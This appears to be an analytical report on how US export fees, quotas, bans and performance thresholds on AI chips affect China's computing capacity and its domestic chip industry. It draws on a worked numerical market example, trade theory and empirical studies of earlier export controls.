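# Export fees, quotas and bans: how partial trade restrictions affect a rival's industry

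## Kinds of trade restriction, and the two effects to compare

Governments restrict trade in advanced technology when they fear that a rival state will use it for military purposes or to overtake their own industry. They can ban exports outright or impose partial restrictions, such as a fee on each sale, a cap on the number of units, or licences only for buyers who accept certain terms. The United States has applied most of these measures to semiconductors (computer chips). Since October 2022 it has focused on the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, with China as the main target.

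American policymakers disagree about whether selling China some good chips is better than selling it none. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), some want to lift controls so that Chinese firms keep relying on American suppliers, while others object that imported chips would fill gaps in what China can make itself. The two camps are partly discussing different effects, the first on China's future chip industry and the second on its current computing power. Permission to sell also doesn't determine how many chips China receives. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China after $2.4 billion of sales in the latest quarter, although US approval was still in place.

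### The instruments

A ban forbids a sale. China's chipmakers, for example, cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines of the Dutch company ASML, which print the finest patterns on a chip. A licensing rule can also act as a ban. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses exports of civilian goods with military uses, reviews many applications under a "presumption of denial". Some lawyers describe this as "effectively barring" the export, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Companies also need a licence to sell controlled US goods to the foreign organisations on BIS's Entity List.

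An export fee is a charge that the seller's government takes on each sale abroad, whatever its legal form. Since January 2026, the United States has charged 25% of the value of Nvidia's H200 chips bound for China, but it collects the money as an import tariff when the chips arrive from Taiwan for a compulsory test before travelling on. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and lawyers dispute whether collecting the fee this way avoids that ban. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, the proclamation that imposed the tariff, exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and public bodies, so the tariff applies to little besides chips in transit. An earlier deal, in August 2025, gave the government 15% of the proceeds from a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20.

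A quota, or volume cap, limits the number of units. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened the way for H200 sales, lets a company ship to China and Macau at most half as many units of a chip as it ships to customers in the United States. A price floor is a minimum price that one government sets or two governments agree on. From 1986, Japanese companies could not sell memory chips in the United States below a price that the Commerce Department calculated from each company's costs.

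A performance threshold is a technical limit above which the seller needs a licence or may not sell at all. The H200 rule sets the limits at a total processing performance of 21,000 (roughly, trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved) and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. Sellers respond to thresholds by designing chips that fall just below them. After BIS restricted two Nvidia chips in October 2022, Nvidia cut the speed of the links between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and offered the slower versions to China, according to the Congressional Research Service. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a limit on each chip also doesn't stop a buyer from connecting many weaker ones.

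A conditional licence permits a sale only if the parties meet stated terms. For the H200, an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the Chinese recipient must screen its customers so that barred organisations cannot use the chips remotely.

A single H200 sale to China is therefore subject to a threshold, a cap, a fee and a set of conditions, which makes it hard to attribute any change in China's industry to one of them. Officials also decide case by case. The rules have changed almost every year, so buyers have reason to develop a domestic supplier even while imports remain available. Chinese firms reportedly already buy older, simpler chips from local suppliers, partly as a hedge against possible future controls, according to *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and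 International Studies, a Washington think tank.

### Limits on buying and limits on selling

The same instrument can point in either of two directions, and the rival's producers fare quite differently under each.

When a government limits what the rival may buy, it shelters the rival's own producers from competition. Ossa and Redding (2026), in *The Economics of Tariffs*, explain the mechanism for an ordinary tariff. A tariff on imported wheat also raises the price of domestic wheat, because buyers treat the two as the same, so domestic farmers grow more. An export fee on AI chips should push the Chinese market the same way, except that the revenue goes to the government that is trying to hold China back. The effect is weaker for chips than for wheat because a processor from Huawei, the Chinese telecom and electronics company, is an imperfect substitute for one from Nvidia. Chinese producers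 can also expand only as far as their supply ceiling, the most they can make at any price while they lack tools, materials or know-how.

A government can instead limit what the rival may sell. The rival's sales fall, but its profit on each unit may rise. A restriction that pushes the price above the cost of supply creates extra profit, called a scarcity rent. Who keeps the rent depends on the design of the restriction. The economist Jim Whitney explains that under a tariff, the importing country's government collects it. Under an import quota, the rent can also stay in the importing country if the government auctions the import licences or gives them to residents. But under a voluntary export restraint, in which the exporting country agrees to limit its own shipments, the exporting country gets the rent.

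An exporter can gain from a restriction even if its sales do not fall. In *Trade Restrictions as Facilitating Practices*, Krishna (1985) modelled one domestic and one foreign firm that make similar products and compete on price. Suppose the government caps the foreign firm's sales at their current level. The domestic firm then knows that if it raises its price, its competitor cannot serve the customers who would switch. So it charges more, at least part of the time, the foreign firm charges more as well, and both earn more than under free trade. The cap has roughly the same effect as a cartel agreement between them. This result holds only for mild caps, and a gain for the exporting firm is not necessarily a gain for its country. De Melo and Winters point out in *Do exporters gain from voluntary export restraints?* that a restraint can force labour and capital out of the industry where they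 are most productive.

Some of the historical cases restricted sellers and others restricted buyers, which limits what they can show about AI chips. The price floor on Japanese memory chips and the quotas on Chinese rocket launches restrained producers that already had competitive products. Those cases are good evidence of what a rival does with scarcity rents, but poor evidence of what happens when it cannot get something it cannot make. The restrictions on engines, telecom equipment and chip-making tools are closer matches because they targeted buyers.

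### Two outcomes that can diverge

These measures should be judged on two separate outcomes. The first is frontier capability, the best performance that a country's industry can reach, in useful quantity, at a given date. In AI, this depends heavily on compute, the processing power available for training and running models, regardless of where the chips came from. The second is the state of the country's domestic substitutes, the products that its own firms make to replace restricted imports. This includes how much those firms earn and produce, and how skilled they become.

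An imported chip adds to Chinese compute as soon as someone installs it, but it may also take a sale away from Huawei. A ban reverses both effects. Huawei loses the sale only if it could have filled the order. When domestic chipmakers already have buyers for every chip they make, extra imports do them little harm, and a ban raises their prices but not their output. Their income, output and skill also don't always rise or fall together.

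The two effects also have different time scales. Lost imports hurt within months, or somewhat later if buyers have stockpiled. Chinese antitrust terms from 2020 require Nvidia to let customers in China buy a year's supply of its processors, according to the Congressional Research Service. Domestic skill takes years to build, because much of it comes from learning by doing, in which costs fall and quality rises as cumulative production grows. In the long run, substitutes that improve enough become part of the country's frontier capability. A restriction could therefore lower a rival's capability for five years and raise it afterwards, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much those five years matter.

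There is evidence that both movements can occur together. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a 2007 US rule that restricted exports to China of goods with military uses. It compares Chinese importers of the restricted goods with importers of goods that officials had dropped from the draft list. The restricted firms' worldwide imports of those goods fell by 55%, so other countries did not make up the loss. Those firms' domestic suppliers more than quadrupled their patent applications in the restricted technologies. Patent applications are evidence of effort, but only weak evidence that the substitutes work.

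Evidence about frontier capability has to cover performance, quantity and date together. In *Back & Forth 5*, a published debate on export controls, Macchiavelli cites two events as anecdotal signs that China is closing in: the phone with an advanced chip that Huawei unveiled in 2023, and the AI models that the Chinese company DeepSeek built with unusually little compute. The phone proves that Huawei could obtain such a chip, but not how many, at what cost or how far behind the leaders. DeepSeek is even weaker evidence for domestic chipmaking, because it used the Nvidia H800, a chip slowed down to fit under the 2022 threshold. Better measures would be the number of chips China makes at a given performance, the share of them that work, and the total compute its developers can use.

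Market share is a poor measure of how well domestic substitutes are doing. TrendForce, a market research firm, projects that domestic makers will hold 50% of China's AI chip market in 2026, according to CSIS. But if a country buys 100 foreign chips and 50 domestic ones, and imports then drop to 50, the domestic share rises from a third to a half even though domestic sales haven't changed. Revenue, units and product quality are more informative. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, used company accounts to estimate that an Entity List designation cut a Chinese firm's revenue by 58% and its employment by 33%, with no significant effect on its solvency. These losses can be consistent with the surge in patents, because the makers of substitutes are often firms that aren't on the list, and a shrinking company can still spend more on research.

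Comparing China's chip industry before and after the controls does not establish either outcome. China adopted a national plan for a world-leading chip industry in 2014, four years before the United States began to tighten its controls. In their reply to Macchiavelli, Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman of the think tank CSIS argue that the relevant test is whether China has advanced faster or slower than it would have without controls, and they believe it has advanced more slowly. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, another CSIS study, warns against drawing conclusions from anecdotes, citing China's solar and electric-car industries as examples. Both grew without export controls, so growth in Chinese chipmaking since 2018 does not by itself show that the controls caused it.

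### The AI chip supply chain

Toolmakers such as ASML build the machines that deposit, print and etch an AI chip's circuits on silicon wafers. Factories use these machines to make processors designed by Nvidia, its American competitor AMD and other companies. The most advanced factories belong to TSMC in Taiwan. Separate companies, mostly in South Korea, make high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Packaging plants join the memory and the processor into a finished chip. Data-centre operators install these chips by the thousand, and many operators rent out compute over the internet to customers who never own a chip.

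The effects on China's capability and on its domestic substitutes depend on what a government restricts. Withholding tools or high-bandwidth memory limits how much China's own chipmakers can produce, so it restrains both. Electronics360's *Export controls slowed China's chip ambitions. They didn't stop them* (2026) reports that China's most advanced production is still constrained by the lack of ASML's best machines, even as the wider domestic industry grows. Withholding finished chips does not reduce what Chinese chipmakers can produce, and it sends Chinese buyers to them. Rented compute adds to capability without any chip entering China. Since 19 November 2026, BIS has required a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere in the world that provide more than a set amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting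 GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

The main cases vary in instrument, direction and target:

| Case | Instrument | Direction | Dates | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | Price floor | Selling | 1986–1996 | Japanese chipmakers |
| Rocket launches | Quota | Selling | 1989–2001 | Chinese, and later Russian and Ukrainian, launch companies |
| Satellites and their parts | Near-ban | Buying and selling | From 1999 | China's space industry |
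| Rocket and aircraft engines | Sale of finished engines without the know-how | Buying | From the 1990s | India's space programme; China's aircraft makers |
| Telecom equipment | Near-ban with exceptions | Buying | ZTE 2016–2018; Huawei from 2019 | Two Chinese companies |
| Chip-making tools | Ban on the best tools, licences for others | Buying | From 2019, wider from 2022 | China's chip factories |
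| AI chips | Threshold; later also fee, cap and conditional licence | Buying | From 2022 | China's AI developers and data centres |
| Rented compute | Licence above a compute threshold | Buying | From November 2026 | Chinese-owned customers of data centres abroad |

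## What a fee, a quota and a ban do to price, quantity and income

A simple example with invented numbers shows how much the three main instruments differ. A country imports AI chips and also makes some itself, and its buyers treat the two as identical. Quantities are in thousands of chips a year and prices in thousands of dollars per chip. At a price of p, buyers want 200 − p chips and domestic producers supply 0.5p − 20. Each $1,000 increase in price therefore reduces purchases by 1,000 chips and raises domestic production by 500. Foreign sellers compete with one another and will supply any number of chips at their cost of $60,000 each.

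Under free trade the price is $60,000. Buyers take 140,000 chips, of which domestic producers make 10,000, for revenue of $0.6 billion.

Now the exporting government charges a 25% fee, or $15,000 a chip, and the sellers pass all of it on. The price rises to $75,000 and buyers cut their purchases to 125,000 chips. Domestic producers also get $75,000 for each chip but owe no fee, so they expand output to 17,500 chips and their revenue roughly doubles, to $1.3 billion.

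Suppose the government instead sets a quota of 65,000 chips, half of what the country imported under free trade. The price rises until buyers want only those 65,000 plus whatever domestic producers make at that price. Solving 200 − p = 65 + (0.5p − 20) gives a price of about $103,300. The country uses 96,700 chips, and domestic revenue reaches $3.3 billion. Under a ban, the country has only domestic chips, and the price rises to $146,700. It uses 53,300 chips, and domestic revenue reaches $7.8 billion, thirteen times the free-trade level.

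### When domestic producers cannot expand

The ban appears to help domestic industry because the example lets that industry grow fivefold. If domestic producers could make at most 20,000 chips, the fee would have the same effect as before, since they made only 17,500 under it. The quota would leave the country with 85,000 chips, and the ban would leave it with 20,000.

A government trying to hold back a rival wants to withhold many chips while sending little money to the rival's producers. One way to compare instruments is by the added revenue per chip withheld, shown in the last column of the table. This is the increase in domestic revenue over free trade, divided by the fall in the number of chips the rival uses.

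| Measure | Price | Chips used | Domestic output | Domestic revenue | Added revenue per chip withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free trade | $60,000 | 140,000 | 10,000 | $0.6 billion | – |
| 25% fee, with or without the ceiling | $75,000 | 125,000 | 17,500 | $1.3 billion | $48,000 |
| Quota, no ceiling | $103,300 | 96,700 | 31,700 | $3.3 billion | $62,000 |
| Ban, no ceiling | $146,700 | 53,300 | 53,300 | $7.8 billion | $83,000 |
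| Quota, ceiling of 20,000 | $115,000 | 85,000 | 20,000 | $2.3 billion | $31,000 |
| Ban, ceiling of 20,000 | $180,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | $3.6 billion | $25,000 |

Without a ceiling, the ban is the most expensive way to withhold a chip and the fee the cheapest. With the ceiling, the order reverses. (Dividing by lost imports instead of lost chips gives smaller figures in the same order.)

The reversal happens because a higher price stops raising domestic output once producers reach their ceiling. Below the ceiling, a price rise means that producers earn more per chip and sell more chips. The average gain in domestic revenue per chip withheld is then 0.5p + 10 thousand dollars in this market, with the price p in thousands of dollars, so it keeps rising as the restriction tightens. At the ceiling, each further $1,000 on the price removes 1,000 chips from use and adds $20 million to domestic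 revenue, or $20,000 per chip. Without a ceiling, the same increase from a price of $100,000 would add about $80 million. A tight restriction on a capped industry therefore withholds most of the chips after output has reached the ceiling, and the average gain falls towards $20,000 per chip.

The height of the ceiling on domestic output matters most here. The full reversal holds for ceilings above 10,000 and below about 27,000 chips. With a ceiling of 30,000, the quota becomes the most expensive instrument and the ban is still the cheapest. Above about 42,000, the original order returns. If domestic producers were already selling all they could make under free trade, every instrument would cost the same $10,000 per chip withheld. Any argument that a ban does or does not "fund" a rival's industry therefore rests on an assumption about this ceiling.

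Different assumptions would change the size of the figures more than their order. If buyers cared less about price, every number in the last column would be higher. If domestic chips were worse than imported ones, as they usually are in the cases that matter, buyers would pay less for them and the numbers would be lower. The results for the ban are the least reliable, because they assume that demand follows a straight line even at prices far above any that buyers have paid.

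Revenue is also only a rough guide to industrial strength. Under the ban with a ceiling, domestic producers earn six times as much revenue as under free trade for twice as many chips. The last of those chips costs $80,000 to make and sells for $180,000. Producers could spend that margin on research or new factories, which could eventually raise the ceiling, or they could pay it to shareholders. Learning by doing depends on the number of chips made, and the ban adds little to that. It raises domestic output by 10,000 chips, compared with 7,500 under the fee, even though it withholds eight times as many chips as the fee does.

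### Who collects the money

Each restriction opens a gap between what buyers pay and the $60,000 that an imported chip costs. Under the fee, the exporting country's treasury collects this gap, which is $15,000 on each of 107,500 imports, or $1.6 billion. Under the quota, the gap is $43,300 on each of 65,000 imports, which creates a scarcity rent of $2.8 billion, or $3.6 billion if domestic producers are at their ceiling. This rent goes to the chip companies if the government gives them the quota, or to traders if it gives them the licences.

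An auction should return the rent to the treasury, since traders would bid up to $43,300 for the right to ship one chip. American economists argued for auctioning US import quotas in the 1980s. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the rents available in 1987 from one group of industries at $3.7 billion, assuming that sellers in all of them competed.

A ban eliminates lawful imports and the lawful rent on them, but smugglers can still profit from the price gap. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reports offers of up to $3.4 million per server, five to six times the US price. In the invented market, the ban raises the price to only two or three times the import cost. The pure rent in the real market is smaller than the markup, because part of the markup covers the smugglers' costs and the risk of getting caught, and a server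 offered at $3.4 million may not have sold at that price.

### When a fee and a quota are equivalent

The 25% fee leaves imports of 107,500 chips. A quota of 107,500 would produce the same price of $75,000, the same number of chips in use and the same domestic revenue. Likewise, a fee of $43,300, or 72%, would have the same effect as the 65,000-chip quota. The economist Jagdish Bhagwati showed in 1965 that for any tariff there is an import quota that gives the same imports and the same domestic price, provided that every market involved is competitive. The only difference is who receives the money. The tightness of a restriction is therefore often more important than whether it is a fee or a quota, but the equivalence fails in several ways that matter for chips.

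Market power is the most obvious, because a few companies sell most advanced chips. Suppose a single foreign company served the invented market without any restriction. It would maximise its profit by selling 65,000 chips at $103,300 each, the same volume and price that the quota produced among competing sellers, so a 65,000-chip quota would change nothing. Bhagwati analysed the general case in *More on the Equivalence of Tariffs and Quotas* (1968). When the foreign supplier is a monopoly, a quota creates no gap between the seller's price and the buyer's, because the seller already charges the full price that buyers will pay for that quantity. The gap therefore no longer indicates how restrictive the quota is.

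Auctions suffer from the same problem. Krishna (1989), in *The Case of the Vanishing Revenues*, models a government that sets a quota and sells licences, each of which lets the holder buy one unit at whatever price the foreign monopolist charges. The monopolist sets its price after seeing the quota. It picks the price at which buyers want exactly the permitted number, so the licences are worthless and the government earns nothing from selling them. Under a mild quota, this happens even if the monopolist must charge the same price in all its markets and would lose customers elsewhere by raising it. In Krishna's example with two equally large markets, where a 1% rise in price cuts sales by about 3%, a licence has no value until the quota falls below one-eighth of free-trade imports. If the restricted market is small compared with the rest of the world, licences gain value under looser quotas.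 Krishna expects real auctions to raise some revenue, because demand is uncertain and a licence is worth holding in case demand rises, but less than is estimated by assuming competition.

Market power on the rival's side has a different effect. Say one company makes all the domestic chips. Under the fee, it cannot charge more than $75,000, because buyers could import as many chips as they wanted at that price. Under the supposedly equivalent quota of 107,500, buyers can turn only to the domestic company once the imports run out. The company maximizes its profit by raising its price to about $79,400 and cutting its output from 17,500 chips to 13,100, even though its revenue falls. A quota can thus enrich a national champion while giving it a reason to make fewer chips, which leaves it poorly prepared to improve them.

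A fee and a quota have different effects when demand grows, even when everyone competes, as *More On The Equivalence Of Tariffs And Quotas* (Kreinin, 1970) pointed out. If buyers in the invented market want 30,000 more chips at any price, the price under the fee stays at $75,000, imports meet all the extra demand, and domestic revenue stays at $1.3 billion. Under the quota of 107,500, the price rises to $95,000, domestic revenue doubles to $2.6 billion, and the country uses 135,000 chips instead of the 155,000 it would use under the fee. In a market growing as quickly as AI chips, a fixed quota becomes tighter every year without any new decision, while a percentage fee does not.

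If demand could turn out higher or lower than expected, the choice between a fee and a quota depends on which mistakes would do the most harm. If buyers want 30,000 fewer chips than expected, use is 95,000 under the fee and 110,000 under the quota, which no longer limits imports. Across the two possibilities, use ranges from 95,000 to 155,000 chips under the fee and from 110,000 to 135,000 under the quota. The fee fixes the extra cost per chip and leaves the quantity uncertain, while the quota limits imports and lets the price change.

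Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out in 1974 which kind of control is better under uncertainty. He considered a planner who wants some amount of a good, such as clean air, and can either name a price for it or order a quantity. With full knowledge the two methods give the same result. With uncertain costs, the advantage of the price method is approximately

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / 2(C″)²

Here σ² is the variance of the uncertain marginal cost, C″ is the rate at which marginal cost rises, and B″, a negative number, is the rate at which marginal benefit changes. If marginal benefit falls faster than marginal cost rises, Δ is negative and the planner should fix the quantity.

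In trade controls, the good is each chip withheld, the benefit is national security and the cost is lost trade. A quota makes sense if danger jumps once the rival passes some number of chips, because overshooting would then be very harmful. One of Weitzman's examples of such a sharp bend in benefits is "the level of defence which just neutralizes an opponent's offence". A fee makes sense if each additional chip adds about the same danger. The formula covers only half of the problem because it leaves out the income of the rival's producers.

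A quota also changes what sellers ship. It limits the number of units, so the scarcity premium is the same on every unit. Take two chips that cost $30,000 and $60,000. A premium of $40,000 raises their prices to $70,000 and $100,000, so the better chip now costs only 43% more than the other instead of twice as much. A 25% fee raises the prices to $37,500 and $75,000, and the better chip still costs twice as much. Buyers under a quota therefore have reason to choose the better chip.

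Japanese vehicles sold in the United States let economists test this, because cars faced a quota from April 1981 while compact trucks faced a 25% tariff from August 1980. In *Quality Change Under Trade Restraints in Japanese Autos*, Feenstra (1988) found substantial upgrading in the cars between 1979 and 1985 and no clear change in the trucks. He put the welfare cost of the car quota at more than $1,000 per imported car in 1983 and 1984. Cars and trucks have different buyers, so the comparison isn't perfect, but the results fit the theory. In *Tariffs vs. Quotas with Endogenous Quality*, Krishna shows that when the foreign seller is a monopolist, whether a quota raises or lowers quality depends on how much the marginal buyer values extra quality compared with buyers on average. For AI chips, a quota that halves the number of units may cut compute by much less than half. Adding a performance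 threshold would limit the upgrading.

### When the seller absorbs the fee

The example made the reasonable starting assumption of full pass-through, meaning that the buyer's price rose by the whole fee. Ossa and Redding review studies of the American tariffs of 2018–19 and 2025–26, which found that the prices importers paid at the border rose by almost the full tariff. This is somewhat puzzling, because the United States buys enough that foreign sellers should have cut their prices to keep its business. Most of the studies compare taxed goods with untaxed ones, so they would miss any effect that tariffs had on the prices of both.

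Retail prices sometimes rose far less than prices at the border. At two large retailers, a 20% tariff was associated with a price increase of only 0.7%. Importers, wholesalers and shops absorbed the difference. Data centres buy chips for their own use, so the border price is a better guide to what they pay.

A single seller usually absorbs part of a fee. With a $15,000 fee, the monopolist in the invented market would raise its $103,300 price by $7,500 and take the other $7,500 out of its margin. Passing on the full fee would lose it too many sales.

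A seller that is sold out may absorb the whole fee. Suppose foreign sellers have 65,000 finished chips for this market, cannot make more in time and have no other customer for them. Buyers bid the price up to $103,300 with or without a fee, because at that price they want exactly 65,000 imports. If the sellers tried to add a $15,000 fee to the price, buyers would take only 42,500 chips, leaving 22,500 unsold. So the sellers pay the fee out of their margin. The treasury collects $975 million, the rival gets as many chips as before at the same price, and its domestic producers gain nothing. Competing sellers under a binding quota also absorb the whole fee, even if their factories have spare capacity, as long as the fee is smaller than the scarcity rent. A fee charged on top of a tight volume cap, as in the US rules for the H200, may therefore move money from the seller to the treasury without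 withholding any more chips.

All this assumes that the seller has no better use for the chips. *Nvidia demand nearly doubles as supply meets only 70%* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia said in August 2026 it could meet only about 70% of customer demand. A company in that position has other customers waiting. If one of them would pay $60,000 for a chip, the seller has no reason to accept $60,000 less a fee from a buyer in China. It will charge the Chinese buyer more or sell the chip elsewhere. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* makes this argument about the H200: because Chinese orders compete with those of existing customers, Nvidia could raise its prices by enough to offset the 25% charge, or by more.

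A sold-out seller can therefore be expected to absorb the fee only on chips it cannot redirect to other customers, such as finished stock of an older model or a version designed for one market. If the chips use factory capacity and memory that other customers want, the seller is more likely to pass the fee on to the buyer or sell the chips elsewhere.

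## How lost imports turn into domestic skill, and what studies have measured

The invented market in the last section covered a single year, but over several years a restriction can also make the rival's producers better at making chips. Buyers who can't get or can't afford imports order from domestic companies. As those companies make more chips, their engineers learn which steps ruin wafers and which machines can run faster, so each working chip costs less to make. Higher output also makes research more profitable. A design change that saves $1,000 per chip is worth $10 million a year to a company that makes 10,000 chips a year, and $50 million to one that makes 50,000. Domestic companies can then use their cheaper and better products to win orders even from buyers who could still import.

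The process stalls if the companies cannot fill the extra orders or if buyers find the chips too poor to order again. If the foreign seller absorbs a fee, buyers have no reason to switch, so the process never starts.

### The learning curve

Economists usually describe learning by doing with a curve that ties cost to all the units a producer has ever made:

c(Q) = c₀ (Q / Q₀)^(−b)

Here c(Q) is the unit cost at cumulative output Q, and c₀ is the unit cost at Q₀. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the unit cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, the cost falls by 20% with each doubling.

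Suppose the domestic producers in the invented market have made 10,000 chips so far and learn at that rate. For the next four years they make the quantities worked out in the last section. (In reality they would expand as their costs fell, which would widen the gaps.)

| Measure | Domestic output over four years | Unit cost afterwards (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Free trade | 40,000 | 60 |
| 25% fee | 70,000 | 51 |
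| Quota, no ceiling | 126,700 | 43 |
| Ban, no ceiling | 213,300 | 37 |
| Quota or ban, ceiling of 20,000 a year | 80,000 | 49 |

Without a ceiling, domestic producers learn most under the ban, but they learn most per chip withheld under the fee. The fee lowers the final cost from 60 to 51 and takes 15,000 chips a year out of use, while the ban lowers it to 37 and takes out almost 87,000. The first doubling of experience requires only 10,000 chips and the fourth requires 80,000, so even a little protection lowers costs considerably. Ranking the policies by revenue gave the opposite order for an industry without a ceiling.

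With the ceiling, costs end up only slightly lower under the ban than under the fee. A government that worries mainly about what its rival learns should therefore be wary of mild restrictions that last for years.

The learning curve counts every chip as the same amount of experience, which is too simple. Experience with one generation of chips may carry over only partly to the next. A factory without EUV machines also gets better at working without them, which is a different skill from using them.

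### From a protected market to exports

In 1984 the economist Paul Krugman showed how a closed home market can turn a company into an exporter, an argument known as "import protection as export promotion". In his model, a home firm and a foreign firm compete in several countries, and each firm's costs fall as it produces more. The home government shuts the foreign firm out of the home market. The home firm takes over those sales and its costs fall, while the foreign firm produces less and its costs rise. This gives the home firm an advantage in third countries too, and its extra sales there lower its costs further. The argument holds whether costs fall through larger scale, research or learning by doing.

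An export ban closes the rival's market from the outside, so it could start the same process. For AI chips, though, half of the mechanism is currently weak, because the foreign firm's costs rise only if it loses volume, and Nvidia has customers elsewhere waiting for the chips it doesn't sell in China. The other half works only if Chinese producers can expand.

Krugman's argument also concerns the relative position of two producers. The home firm's customers pay more, often for a worse product. When those customers are AI developers, this reduces their capability, which is what the restricting government wants.

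### Why expectations matter

Investment depends at least as much on the trade rules that firms expect as on the rules in force. Suppose a chipmaker could spend $1 billion on a factory that takes two years to build and then earns $300 million for each year that imports stay restricted. Even ignoring interest, the restriction must last more than five years for the factory to pay off. If the chipmaker expects a trade deal in three years, it won't build, however tight the ban is today. If it expects a modest fee to become a ban, it may build straight away.

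In principle, a government could use expectations to slow its rival. Bai, Jin and Lu (2025), in *Technological rivalry and optimal dynamic policy in an open economy*, study a country that sets trade and research policy while firms abroad decide how much to invest in innovation. Its best plan is to commit in advance to a path of export taxes. In the one-sector economy described in an earlier draft, the tax rises over time, but by less and less. Foreign prices are then high today and relatively lower in future. Foreign firms expect less profit from research and face higher interest rates, so the foreign country innovates less and produces more.

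The plan lacks credibility because foreign firms know the government will later gain by raising the tax above the promised level. A government that cannot commit to a future tax has to influence the rival's research indirectly, by subsidising research at home. Frequent changes to US chip rules make such a commitment hard to believe. The model is only a loose guide to chip policy because its government wants higher living standards at home and has no security aims.

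### What the rival stops learning from imports

Losing imports can help domestic producers learn, but it can also deprive them of knowledge, since engineers who use a foreign product can study how it works and build on it. Ma, Wang and Zhu (2026) model both effects together in *Trade War and Technology Rivalry*. In their model, restrictions reduce the knowledge that reaches the rival through trade. They also change the size of each producer's market, and with it the reward for research.

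The result depends on how much knowledge flows fall when trade falls. In the November 2025 draft, Ma and colleagues estimated this from patent citations between countries from 1996 to 2019. Countries that exchange ideas may also trade more for other reasons, so they looked for changes in trade that had an outside cause. One such cause was better aircraft, which cut transport costs most for distant countries and for goods that are valuable for their weight. They found that a 10% increase in trade raises knowledge flows by roughly 3% to 5%.

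If knowledge flows vary with the import share raised to the power 0.4, the middle of that range, a rival whose import share is halved loses about a quarter of the knowledge that those imports bring. It loses 60% if the share is cut by 90%, and all of it only under a complete ban. The rival would then learn the most per unit from the last few imports it still receives. This is plausible for a product that engineers can take apart, because they can learn from one sample much of what they would learn from a thousand. But the estimate comes from ordinary changes in trade and may not hold when imports are close to zero.

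In the model, US export controls lead Chinese firms to do more research in the affected sectors, but the loss of knowledge outweighs the extra research, leaving Chinese technology less advanced than it would have been without the controls. American firms do less research because their market has shrunk. In the 2025 draft, real income falls by 0.39% in China and 0.06% in the United States. In the 2026 version, technological progress also slows in both countries.

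The draft also calculates which taxes on trade with China would suit the United States best. A government that cared only about American incomes would subsidise exports to China in sectors such as machinery and information technology, to give American firms more reason to innovate. This would raise US income by 3.95% and China's by 6.49%. A government that also wanted to make China poorer would set export taxes high enough to stop the trade, which would raise US income by 1.43% and lower China's by 1.05%. These figures cover only national income, and a country could lose very little of it while falling years behind in advanced chips.

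### The 2007 "China rule"

The study of the 2007 US rule has an unusually good comparison group. In July 2006, BIS published a draft list of 77 product classes that would need a licence if they were for military use in China. After a review, officials dropped 18 and controlled the other 59. Liu and colleagues followed the Chinese importers of both sets until 2013.

The rule was formally a partial restriction, since it allowed civilian sales. But American exporters were liable if they should have known about a military use, and many avoided doubtful customers altogether. Compared with importers of the dropped goods, the affected firms' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5%, while their research spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Applications rose by 65.1% in technologies related to the controlled goods and by 41.6% in unrelated ones, so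 the firms were evidently doing more than copying what they could no longer buy.

The increase in patent applications among Chinese suppliers was narrower, with no significant change outside the related technologies. Applications rose 361%, but from a very low base. They went from about one a year per fifty firms to one per eleven, an increase of 0.07 per supplier. Across the 1,321 affected suppliers in the sample, that is about 90 extra applications a year.

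Another weakness of the supplier result is that Liu and colleagues identified suppliers from tax invoices that begin only in 2014, seven years after the rule. A company that developed a substitute after 2007 and won an affected customer because of it would count as having been a supplier all along, which could exaggerate the response.

The results for importing firms are stronger, though not equally strong for every measure. When Liu and colleagues paired each affected firm with a very similar unaffected one, the increase in patents remained, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant. In a second check, on a smaller sample, the rise in total patents was also uncertain. The rise in related patents remained in both checks. Firms were also granted more patents, which makes it less likely that they were filing copies of foreign inventions.

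Officials considered military usefulness, American export volumes and whether other countries sold the same goods when deciding which goods to drop, so the selection wasn't random. China's government may have favoured the militarily useful technologies even without the American rule. The affected firms patented more, but their sales fell by 3.4% relative to the other group. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra patents led to lasting improvements in technology or productivity.

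### Companies on the Entity List

Studies of individual companies on the Entity List have less consistent results. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2025), in *Technological Decoupling?*, matched Chinese firms on the list with unlisted firms in the same sector that had similar patent records. After being added to the list, firms filed 9.9% fewer patents, or 14.0% fewer when the count is adjusted for quality using later citations.

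Lost research partnerships explain most of the fall in patenting. Listed firms worked less with American inventors, and patenting dropped among firms that had worked with them before. Firms without American partners showed no significant decline, and some became more likely to patent. Firms that already had many patents also coped better.

Albertson and colleagues cite four studies by other researchers that found listed firms innovate more. Some of these measure research spending relative to a firm's size. Hayakawa and Yang's *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (2025) shows how that ratio can mislead. It covers companies traded on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges from 2015 to 2022. In its main comparison, being placed on the list had no significant effect on research spending, but total assets fell by about 6%. The ratio rises when a firm shrinks, even if its research spending stays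 the same.

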